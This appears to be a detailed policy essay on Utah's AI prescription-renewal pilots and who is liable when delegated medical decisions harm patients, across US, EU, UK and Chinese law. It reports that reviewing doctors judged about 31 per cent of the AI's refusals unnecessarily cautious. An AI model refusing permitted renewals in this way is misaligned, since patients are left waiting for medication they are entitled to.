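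Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after the partnership began. In July, Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon, according to the Associated Press report *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). The state doesn't appear to have announced the switch since. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026, but Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) described the service as still available in November, which suggests that the state extended the agreement.

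### What happened to 2,317 requests

Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The figures come from data that Doctronic gave the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data, and KUER, a public radio station, published the findings on 22 October. Nonalgorithmic repeats the figures but doesn't explain what happened to the more than 1,700 other requests.

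Refusals by the AI probably account for only some of the uncompleted requests. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and declined the other 28 per cent. At those rates, it would have declined about 650 of the 2,317 requests and recommended renewal for about 1,670. That would leave more than a thousand requests that the AI neither declined nor completed.

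Some patients may have asked for a drug that isn't on the list, failed the identity check or given up when they had to provide a selfie. Doctronic's doctors may have taken over other requests, and some of those patients may still have got their tablets. The 72 per cent figure may also exclude requests that ended before the AI made a recommendation.

The completion rate of about a quarter is hard to judge until the state publishes a breakdown of the incomplete cases. If most of those patients gave up, the service is failing people it was meant to help, but if most wanted drugs outside the list, the limits are working as intended. Many escalations could mean that the AI is properly cautious or that it can't handle ordinary cases.

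Doctronic says its AI agrees with human doctors 97 per cent of the time, but it defines agreement generously, counting every case in which either of two doctors accepted the AI's recommendation to renew. The first doctor to review each case accepted the recommendation 91 per cent of the time, and a second doctor then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. If the company had required both doctors to accept, the figure couldn't have been higher than 91 per cent.

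A second opinion is reasonable, because doctors often disagree and the first may have been too strict. But there is no mention of a second doctor checking the cases the first approved, where the first may have been too lenient. Without such a check, the procedure could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If that information left out a patient's kidney disease, both doctors could agree with a wrong decision by the AI. The state has since begun its own review, which relies on ten volunteer clinicians.

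In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. If doctors reviewed all of the nearly 600 completed renewals, those 13 are a little over 2 per cent of the total, which roughly fits the company's 97 per cent figure. In phase one, a doctor can stop such a renewal before the patient gets the tablets. In phase three, if doctors checked 5 to 10 per cent of renewals at random, they would expect to see about one of the 13, and only after it had gone to the pharmacy.

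The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months and rates the disagreements up to then as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside security test found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office thought harm to ordinary users unlikely. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events at all. These results are weak evidence about the safety of an AI working alone, because a doctor had approved every renewal. Some harms, such as rising potassium, could also go unnoticed for months.

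The doctors also reviewed the AI's refusals. They agreed with 69 per cent and called the other 31 per cent too cautious. The AI declined 28 per cent of cases, so roughly one case in 11 was an unnecessary refusal. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Fewer patients would then have to wait for a doctor, but the reviewers would need to check the AI again, because the earlier agreement rate came from a more cautious version.

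### The licensing board asks for a halt

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which is dated 20 April. Perrone dates it to March, possibly because of a board meeting that month at which Zach Boyd, the director of the AI office, explained the pilot.

They complained that they heard about the pilot only after it had started. They also argued that every renewal is a new clinical decision, because the prescriber may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's medical history or situation has changed after six months.

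The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals reviewed the pilot before launch and that the pilot included many of their suggestions. It adds that the programme already met the standard of care because a doctor was approving every renewal, and that the board's role is advisory.

The reply about doctors' approval is a good reason not to stop phase one hastily, but it doesn't address the board's main objection. That objection applies most strongly to the later phases, when patients will get renewals that no doctor has assessed beforehand. The officials could say they will use the evidence from phase one to decide whether to start those phases, but that evidence comes from doctors who saw only what the AI had collected.

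Other doctors have asked for safeguards without calling for a halt. In June, the 163,000-member American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong protections and continued oversight by physicians. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human, but he doesn't oppose AI prescribing. He and other experts want the AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

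Perrone reported in July that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. The state has since given clinicians a larger role. Members of the licensing board now meet regularly with the AI office in a working group that comments on new proposals, and outside evaluators will also vet those proposals.

### Blood tests the AI cannot see

The most specific disagreement is about medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has been getting, but a doctor's record also contains blood results, blood pressure readings, diagnoses and notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) considers whether Doctronic should have to get that record before it renews a prescription.

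The office accepts that the full record is better. It gives the example of a drug that a doctor stopped at a recent visit but whose old prescription still looks active in the database. But it argues that many ordinary renewals don't involve a full record either. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without studying each one closely. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency supply of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval.

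The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison is weak. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. Past results also matter most for long-term conditions, which are the ones Doctronic's service covers.

The office considered requiring access to patients' records, but preferred to have Doctronic encourage patients to share them or have a free video appointment, and note why any declined. Patients could decline both and still get a renewal. The office worried that a requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up 22 per cent of adults in Utah by one estimate.

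It justified the softer rule partly by saying that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the list, which includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose depends on blood tests, and spironolactone, which can raise potassium. The same memorandum proposes that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, have a blood test on file within 30 days of their first renewal and see a doctor around day 90. It also proposes current laboratory results for patients on certain drugs that prevent clots, but no such test for patients on ACE inhibitors.

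In August, Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues criticised the pilot in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Nonalgorithmic quotes their central objection: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They say that public documents don't show that the AI can read laboratory results or doctors' notes. For example, its rules might require it to call a doctor if a patient's potassium is too high. If the 62-year-old woman's last result is in her GP's computer and the AI can't open it, the AI won't call a doctor under that rule, even if the result is too high.

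Their objection holds for rules based on test results, but a rule can also apply when a result is missing. Doctronic could require the AI to call a doctor whenever it can't find a kidney and potassium test from the past year for a patient on an ACE inhibitor. The proposals for chlorthalidone and the clot-preventing drugs already work somewhat like this. Such a rule would send many more patients to a doctor, including some who had an adequate test elsewhere. The state would lose some of the convenience it hoped for, but it wouldn't have to rely on patients to remember when they last had blood taken.

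Asking the patient is better than nothing, because she may know that she had a test and that nobody called her about it. But she is unlikely to remember her potassium level, and she may have missed a call.

Some of the office's proposals, such as removing flecainide, are now in force. The *Frequently Asked Questions* list that removal and the new count for phase two as changes to the contract, but don't mention a new rule on access to records.

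### The case from access and cost

Supporters of the pilot point to the harm patients suffer when they run out of medicine. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal to the state. Patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment with a new doctor, and those in remote counties may have to drive a long way. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for one of its video visits. The service is open at night, and the state has heard informally that people find its support for several languages helpful.

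Without AI renewal, a patient who has no regular doctor may go without medication. This considerably strengthens the case for AI renewal, as it did for AI-drafted exercise plans when a GP would otherwise have offered no plan.

The national figures behind the case are less convincing. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30 per cent of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription. That 30 per cent includes patients who can't afford the drug, and a cheaper renewal doesn't lower its price. Other people stop because of side effects or forget to take it. The 125,000 figure is therefore evidence of a large problem, but it doesn't measure how much of that problem faster renewals could solve.

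Utah has little evidence of benefit so far because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. It could already count how many of the 2,317 requests ended with the patient getting the drug on time, including requests the AI passed to a doctor.

The service may also fail to reach some of the people who need it most. Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy magazine, notes that patients need internet access and a photo of an old label, and must start the request themselves. A patient who learns at the pharmacy counter that she has no renewals left may still go home without her tablets.

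Easier renewals have a drawback for patients who do have a doctor. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises a commentary by the health law scholar Michelle Mello, who warns that fewer visits for renewals mean fewer chances for preventive care. A doctor who sees the 62-year-old about her tablets might also ask about the tightness in her chest. The agreement's limit on repeat renewals partly protects against this, but the required visit can be by video with any clinician licensed in Utah, who may not know about the message she sent last month.

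### Who handed over the decision

Utah gave permission, Doctronic decided to use the AI and supplied the doctors who supervise it, and the patient chose and paid for the service. Her GP never chose to delegate anything to Doctronic. In Tianjin, by contrast, the hospital treating the patients ran the trial, and its physicians could overrule the AI. Flok's case is closer to Utah's, but an NHS trust responsible for the patients' care hired the company.

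In Utah, every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, who approves it either directly or through a protocol written for the AI. Formally, this resembles an ordinary refill protocol, with software in place of the nurse. But a doctor who writes a protocol for a clinic usually has the patients' records and can ask patients to come in. Doctronic's named doctor may never have any contact with the patient, and the licensing division has agreed not to enforce certain professional conduct rules against doctors who only lend their names in this way. That doctor's supervision could be very limited once the later phases begin.

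The renewal process in the agreement has no step for telling the patient's GP. Suppose the 62-year-old's walking plan has worked so well that her GP has told her to halve her tablets and come back in a month. If the GP didn't write a new prescription, the database would still show the old dose. The patient might mention the change when the AI asked about her dose, or she might photograph the bottle and accept the old dose printed on the label.

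This arrangement also limits what we can predict from surveys of clinicians. In LaRocco and colleagues' survey of American prescribers, only 24 per cent would let an AI renew even a low-risk drug for an uncomplicated patient without sign-off. Utah didn't need their agreement or the licensing board's. If a company can get a state's permission and find a few willing doctors, the reluctance of most other doctors may do little to stop it.

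### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has since approved more pilots, and two of them involve starting a treatment.

| Company | What the AI may do | Does it start a treatment? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | No |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric drugs | No |
| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions | No |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe approved skin treatments | Yes |
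| Expect Fitness | Assess patients, screen their symptoms and give physical therapy exercises | Yes |

The three renewal services follow the same basic plan, in which a doctor approves every renewal during the first phase. Their drug lists range from about 20 to about 200 drugs, and none includes a controlled substance. Legion's psychiatric drugs may be harder to renew safely from on-screen answers, because someone whose depression is getting worse may not notice or report it.

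Nolla's pilot is the first state-regulated way for an AI to issue an initial prescription, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), and a doctor must review every case. Nolla's AI makes a larger decision than Doctronic's, since it must identify the condition and choose a drug, but it has less authority than Doctronic's will have if Doctronic's pilot reaches phase two.

Starting one treatment can be safer than continuing another. A patient can see whether an acne cream is irritating her skin and stop using it, whereas someone on a clot-preventing drug may not know that she is bleeding internally. Acne treatment still needs some care, because doctors avoid certain creams during pregnancy. The AI office says it is less willing to test an AI when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. By that standard, a new prescription for acne cream is a better candidate for delegation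 than some of the renewals on Doctronic's list.

Expect Fitness adds exercise to the programme. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the new clinical work includes physical therapy for women who have recently given birth. The company presumably needed the state's permission because its AI assesses and treats patients, which is normally the work of licensed therapists. An app that only suggested a daily walk would probably not need permission.

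As with Flok, the exercises are probably less dangerous than a screening mistake. Blood clots are more common in the weeks after giving birth, and a sore, swollen calf could be a clot that needs urgent treatment. The approved work includes symptom screening, so the AI should send a patient with these symptoms to a doctor, as long as its questions cover her legs and she answers accurately.

Mello warned about this kind of growth before the acne and physical therapy pilots. She considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low-risk, but Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that she told a broadcaster that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone intended. Utah went from renewals to initial prescriptions within a year, before there was a clear case for letting Doctronic's AI work without a doctor's approval. But the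 state still required doctors to review the initial prescriptions and limited them to one mild condition.

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. If they offer these services to their own patients, the decision to delegate will move closer to clinicians who can see those patients' records and blood tests. If they only help to evaluate the pilots, patients' GPs will still have no say in whether an AI renews their prescriptions.

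## Who is answerable when a delegated decision harms a patient

A patient harmed by a doctor's careless prescription renewal can usually sue the doctor or the doctor's employer and complain to the licensing board. When an AI issues the renewal, several people and organisations can each say that someone else was in charge. Nonalgorithmic's summary of the critique by Jaiswal and colleagues lists five in Utah: the developer, the contracted doctor, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

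Two invented harms show how the law might divide responsibility. Both happen to the 62-year-old woman with high blood pressure.

In the potassium case, an AI renews the patient's ACE inhibitor for 90 days although her last blood test was 14 months ago. Her potassium is already too high, and six weeks later it disturbs her heart rhythm and puts her in intensive care. In the chest pain case, the patient tells an exercise app that her chest feels tight when she walks uphill. The app's AI lengthens her walks anyway, and she has a heart attack on one of them.

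No court seems to have ruled on a case quite like either, so the likely outcomes have to come from general rules.

### If a clinician approved it, could have vetoed it or never saw it

To win a negligence claim in the United States, a patient must show that someone owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused her injury. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the circumstances. The details vary by state.

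| Clinician's part | Potassium case | Chest pain case |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the decision | Probably liable if a competent prescriber would have wanted a test first | Probably liable if her report was on the screen or easy to find |
| Could have vetoed it | Depends on whether the clinician had agreed to check, and had time to | The same, but the error is easier to spot |
| Never saw it | Liable only for a bad protocol or poor supervision | Liable only for a bad protocol or poor supervision |

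A clinician who approves an AI's draft is generally responsible for it as their own decision. The AI's involvement is no defence if a competent colleague would have rejected the draft.

Fault is harder to assign when the doctor has a power of veto. A doctor who agreed to check the queue every day and didn't has a weak defense. But if the clinic let renewals go out while the doctor was on leave and nobody was covering, the clinic is more clearly at fault. American hospitals and clinics are usually liable for their employees' negligence, and in many states they are also liable for their own unsafe systems.

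A clinician who never saw the case may still have had a duty to supervise. The doctor who signed the AI's protocol could be liable for leaving a blood test out of it, just as if a nurse had followed it. The woman's own GP had no part in the renewal and probably isn't liable for it, but might share the blame for not ordering a blood test in 14 months.

Causation could decide the potassium case. If a test at renewal would have shown the high potassium, a competent prescriber would have acted on it. If her potassium was normal at the time and rose only because she later started taking ibuprofen, the test wouldn't have helped. In the chest pain case, the app's records contain her warning, and a clinician would normally tell her to stop exercising until a doctor had assessed her. The company could still argue that she would have had the heart attack anyway.

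American pharmacists also share responsibility for the prescriptions they fill. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles asks how that duty applies when an AI made the decision. Drug Topics points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, while Doctronic's AI can't. A blood pressure check would not have revealed the patient's potassium level, however.

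### Suing the software maker

The patient could also claim that the software was defective. Under product liability law, she may not have to prove that its maker was careless, only that the product was unreasonably dangerous. American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product, and a company that also provides medical care can argue that it sold a service.

In many states, she would have to show that a safer design was practical, which looks fairly easy in both cases. The renewal software could have passed her to a doctor when it found no recent blood test, and the exercise app could have stopped her plan as soon as she reported chest tightness.

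Makers of prescription drugs and devices often rely on the "learned intermediary" rule, which lets them meet their duty to warn patients by properly warning the doctor. If a GP approved the renewal, the software company could argue that it had warned the GP to check for blood tests. The argument is much weaker if the AI acted alone, because no doctor was there to act on the warning.

### Doctronic's terms and Utah's waivers

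Contracts and waivers can divide responsibility before anything goes wrong, as in Utah. Doctronic's *Terms of Service* name a licensed doctor as the prescriber of every renewal, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". They also state that the patient has a doctor-patient relationship with that doctor, and that each renewal is the doctor's practice of medicine.

These terms are better for patients than the ones critics described earlier. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarizes Michelle Mello's March commentary, notes that those terms disclaimed liability for the system. Jaiswal and colleagues reported in August that the terms denied any doctor-patient relationship. Doctronic now limits its broadest disclaimers to its free chat tool.

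The company's terms still cap its total liability for renewals at the limits of the relevant professional and technology insurance, but they don't give the amount. If the insurance covered $1 million and the woman's losses came to $3 million, she could recover at most $1 million from the company, unless a court refused to enforce the cap. The cap protects the company, so she might recover more from the doctor.

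She would also have to take most disputes with Doctronic to private arbitration, individually and without a jury. She could have opted out by writing to the company within 30 days of registering or accepting the terms. In the potassium case, she falls ill after six weeks, past that deadline.

Utah granted its waivers in the contract it signed with Doctronic, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The state promised not to discipline doctors who only lend their names, provided they have no direct contact with the patient or another healthcare provider.

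| Party | What it answers for | How the documents protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Operating and monitoring the AI | Insurance-based cap and arbitration |
| Named doctor | Every renewal, as its prescriber | No discipline for only lending a name |
| State offices | Overseeing the pilot | Doctronic must cover claims against them that arise from its work |
| Pharmacist | Dispensing the drug | Can refer a renewal to a Doctronic doctor, but gets no waiver |
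| Patient | Giving honest answers | Doesn't pay for the AI's errors unless she knowingly misled it or seriously broke the terms |

A patient could sue the named doctor over a renewal the doctor never saw, but the licensing division has agreed not to discipline the doctor for that arrangement. This waiver, as written, probably doesn't cover a doctor who reads and approves renewals, because that doctor does more than let their name be used. Doctors who review renewals would then have less protection from discipline than those who don't.

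The contract preserves patients' legal remedies, so the woman can still bring a claim. But the state excused the AI from the usual telehealth duty to create a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic promises in its proposal to log every decision, so the evidence should exist. She may need a lawyer to get it, whereas an ordinary patient could ask for her records.

### Device or practice of medicine

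American states license doctors, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Perrone reports that Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine and wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees that an AI that interprets test results, doses drugs and counsels patients sounds more like a human practitioner than a device.

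The FDA explains which decision-support software it regulates in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that isn't legally binding. Software for clinicians is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a potassium result in a patient's record.
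3. It gives a clinician recommendations and isn't meant to replace or direct the clinician's judgement.
4. It lets the clinician review the basis for a recommendation independently, so the clinician doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

An AI that drafts a renewal for the woman's GP and shows its reasons could meet all four conditions. The FDA added in its January 2026 guidance that it doesn't intend to enforce device rules when software offers a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. That makes it easier for a company to offer a GP one drafted prescription to accept or reject.

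An AI that sends the renewal to the pharmacy by itself fails the third and fourth conditions, because no clinician receives a recommendation or reviews its basis. The FDA also says that its existing device policies apply to software for patients. On this reading, Doctronic's AI would be a device, at least after doctors stop approving each renewal. The exemption therefore depends partly on how much authority the clinician keeps.

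The FDA has nevertheless not intervened in Utah's pilot. It declined to comment because it considered the matter outside its remit, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants Utah to suspend the programme, quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article that says the chatbot should probably count as a device, but that "nothing will happen" unless the FDA acts.

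The FDA's inaction could make the company easier to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a high-risk device blocks many state-law claims about its safety. A company without approval can't use that defence. But the patient also loses the safety evidence that the FDA would have required before the AI could renew her tablets.

### A bill to make AI a prescriber

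Under federal law, only a licensed practitioner can prescribe certain drugs. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, which helps explain why a doctor's name still appears on every renewal.

H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act, would remove the need for a named human prescriber. According to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), AI could qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it. David Schweikert, a Republican congressman from Arizona, introduced the bill in January 2025, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. A similar bill from 2023 never left committee. This one will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

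The bill doesn't specify which drugs or settings it would cover or whether a doctor would have to review the prescriptions, and it doesn't settle liability. A patient harmed by an AI practitioner would still need a human or a company to sue. Under Doctronic's terms, the patient at least has a named doctor. If the bill removed that doctor and no state law made anyone else answerable in the doctor's place, she would have to rely on claims against the company.

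The bill would require FDA approval, which Utah's pilot does not have. Stephan Fihn, a professor of medicine at the University of Washington, told the medical news site MedPage Today that the bill seemed premature, but that AI prescribing could be good if it were well tested and highly regulated.

States are acting without Congress. Perrone reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank. Adam Meier, its health policy director, attributes much of the opposition to health workers' economic fears. Some clinicians may well fear for their jobs, but the question of who pays an injured patient remains open.

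### Exercise advice has fewer gatekeepers

A company that gives exercise advice in the United States doesn't need a prescriber. Physical therapists need a licence, but in most states anyone can work as a personal trainer, so the company may have no licensed person for a patient to sue or report to a board.

Whether an app is regulated as a medical device depends largely on what the company claims about it. The FDA's 2026 policy leaves low-risk general wellness products unregulated, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* adds that such products must avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment. An app that helps people get fitter can stay outside device law, while one that offers to treat heart disease or back pain probably can't, even though both could give the woman the same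 walking plan.

The label also affects her chances in court. American courts often enforce the waivers people sign at gyms but are much less willing to let a waiver shield a healthcare provider from liability for negligent treatment. So in the chest pain case, the company would want to call its app a fitness product, while her lawyer would want to argue that it provided medical care.

If Doctronic's AI renews a patient's tablets, she has a named doctor and a claim up to the insurance limits. If she asks its free chat tool for a walking plan, the terms describe the answer as general health information and disclaim liability for it. Users also agree not to use the tool for chest pain. A court might not enforce all of these terms, but as written they give her far less protection for the walking plan than she has for the tablets.

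When a clinician prescribes exercise, ordinary negligence law applies much as it does to drugs. A physiotherapist who approves longer walks after reading that a patient's chest feels tight would have little defence. *Collaborative AI for precision neurorehabilitation* (Liew, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, in rehabilitation after damage to the nervous system, the clinician and patient set limits, such as a maximum dose of practice, and that the clinician can change the AI's plan. The clinician would probably be answerable for those limits and for any plan they approved.

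### European Union: oversight and strict liability

EU law requires a drug prescription to come from a professional qualified to issue it, so a service like Doctronic's would need a prescriber. The EU also regulates the software.

Under EU medical device rules, software that informs treatment decisions is at least Class IIa, and it moves up one or two classes if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An AI that renews ACE inhibitor prescriptions or an app that treats back pain would therefore need outside certification. A general fitness app would not, because it is not a medical device.

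AI in a device that needs such certification also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The hospital or clinic must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 doesn't require a clinician to approve every decision, so an AI that acts unless a clinician vetoes it could comply. But a clinic that gave a GP 20 minutes to review 60 renewals would find it hard to call that oversight effective.

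These duties don't apply to medical devices yet, so the patient couldn't rely on Article 14 if the two harms happened today. An amendment agreed in 2026 moved the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements.

The new Product Liability Directive will help the injured patient sooner. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI. The manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect even if it wasn't careless, and it remains responsible for defects introduced by its own later updates.

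The directive makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. In the potassium case, a company could therefore lose by withholding its AI's logs.

A clinician's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. If a GP approved the bad renewal, the patient could still claim her full loss from the software company, which might then recover a share from the GP. The company also can't use a contract to limit its liability to her under the directive. In the United States, Doctronic's terms try to limit the company's liability to patients this way.

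The clinician's own liability still depends on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. A patient who used older software will have to rely on the previous product liability rules, which did not clearly cover software.

### United Kingdom and China

In the UK, only certain registered professionals may prescribe prescription-only medicines. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, holds them responsible for the prescriptions they sign, including repeats, and for decisions they make with AI's help. A British GP who approved the woman's renewal without checking for a blood test could face both a negligence claim and a professional investigation.

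If no clinician saw the exercise plan, it matters whether the company is a registered healthcare provider. Flok Health is registered, so it has to provide safe care as well as safe software, and the Care Quality Commission can prosecute a provider whose unsafe care causes avoidable harm. A company that offers only general fitness advice normally doesn't need to register. The Health and Care Professions Council, which regulates physiotherapists, tells its registrants to delegate only to someone with the right knowledge and skills and to keep supervising them. It wrote that rule for people, and the rule fits poorly when an app makes decisions that no physiotherapist delegated.

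British product liability law is less clear than the EU's new rules. Parliament passed the Consumer Protection Act 1987 when most products were physical objects, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software supplied online. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act.

China has the most direct rule against AI prescribing. Its 2022 rules for online healthcare require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription. They forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically or to replace the doctor in diagnosis and treatment. A Chinese online clinic that let an AI renew the woman's tablets would break the rules even if no one was harmed.

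The transplant trial in Tianjin took place in a hospital, where physicians could overrule the AI, so the online rules didn't directly cover it. The rules are less clear on whether an online doctor may submit a prescription that an AI has filled in. The ban on automatic prescriptions applies to drugs, but the ban on replacing doctors could also cover exercise used as medical treatment. Neither ban covers an ordinary fitness app.

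Under China's Civil Code, the hospital is normally liable when its staff's negligence harms a patient. If a defective medical device caused the harm, the patient can claim from either the manufacturer or the hospital without first working out which was more to blame. A hospital that pays can recover the money from a manufacturer at fault.

### How mock jurors treat clinicians who use AI

American juries decide many malpractice cases, so jurors' attitudes to AI may matter as much as the formal rules. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation. In every scenario, the treatment harmed the patient.

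When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted its advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, physicians gained no similar protection by rejecting its advice and giving standard care. Physicians were therefore safest when they followed an AI that recommended standard care.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 73 per cent sided with the patient if the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50 per cent if the AI had missed it too.

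If jurors treat prescribers similarly, they will judge a GP who dismisses the AI's warning about an old blood test more harshly than one whose AI gave no warning. The same would apply to a physiotherapist who overrode an alert about chest pain. That is fair when the warning was good, but it could also push clinicians to act on every alert, including the many false ones, because each alert they ignore could become evidence against them.

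Neither study included a prescription renewal, an exercise plan, or an AI that had acted without a clinician. Participants judged short written cases alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another.

### Should liability follow approval or control?

There is a good case for holding clinicians responsible for what they approve. The clinician is often the last person who can stop a bad decision, and has the training and licence to do so. Holding clinicians responsible also gives patients an identifiable person to hold to account. Clinicians who could blame the AI for drafts they had signed would have less reason to read them carefully. The American College of Physicians wants AI in medicine to meet established standards of practice, which include a physician's responsibility for care.

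LaRocco and colleagues take the opposing view, that liability should fall on the institutions that control how a system is designed and used. The company decides what data the AI reads and when it calls a doctor, and the clinic decides how many drafts the doctor must check in an hour. A GP who can change none of this may have only formal control over the result. One prescriber in their survey said they would never want to use AI if clinicians had to take any of the blame for its mistakes.

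Who pays for harm can affect whether a company makes its software safer. Suppose one AI renewal in 100,000 causes $1 million of harm that a missing-test rule would have prevented. The average cost is $10 per renewal, more than twice Doctronic's $4 fee. The company has a strong reason to add the rule if it has to pay that cost, but if the named doctor's insurer pays instead, the company can keep the fee and leave the software as it is.

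LaRocco and colleagues suggest dividing liability by the kind of uncertainty. If several drugs were reasonable and the clinician chose one, the clinician would more naturally answer for the result. If the AI had too little information about patients like this one and failed to detect this, the developer would. But a court would need a reliable record of the AI's uncertainty, and the developer's system would produce that record. The potassium case doesn't fit the scheme well either, because the AI could have extensive information about ACE inhibitors and still lack this patient's blood test.

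Control is also hard to measure, and companies can change who formally holds it. Under Doctronic's terms, its video doctors retain ultimate clinical responsibility "regardless of review of AI Tool Output". Such a contract can assign responsibility to a doctor without giving the doctor more time or information. If courts looked only at who formally had the final say, the company could protect itself by having a doctor click an approval button.

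The better rule is probably to hold clinicians responsible for what they could reasonably have noticed and changed, and the company and the clinic responsible for the rest. In the chest pain case, a physiotherapist who had the woman's message on the screen and approved longer walks should share the liability, even if the AI suggested them. In the potassium case, a GP who saw only "renewal recommended" and had 20 seconds to decide should bear much less liability than the people who designed the screen and set the workload. But a GP who accepts that workload for months without objecting is also partly to blame.

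This rule would make cases slower and more expensive if the patient had to prove each party's share. She should be able to recover her full loss from the company or the healthcare provider, and they can divide the bill afterwards, much as the EU directive and China's Civil Code allow for defective products. That would be hard on a small company whose software was only partly at fault, but the company, unlike the woman in intensive care, can buy insurance against that risk before it offers the service.

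## Designs that keep clinicians in control

How much a clinician can notice and change depends largely on the system's design. Developers and clinics choose which decisions reach a clinician, what the screen shows, and how much the AI may do before anyone has checked its track record. Few of these designs have had a proper trial, so the evidence for most of them comes from calculations, surveys and simulations.

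### Limits the AI cannot exceed

A hard limit is a rule that blocks an action however confident the AI is. For medication, limits can cover which drugs the AI may handle, the highest dose, and the conditions that rule a drug out. For exercise, they can cap intensity and progression, and stop the plan if the patient reports chest pain.

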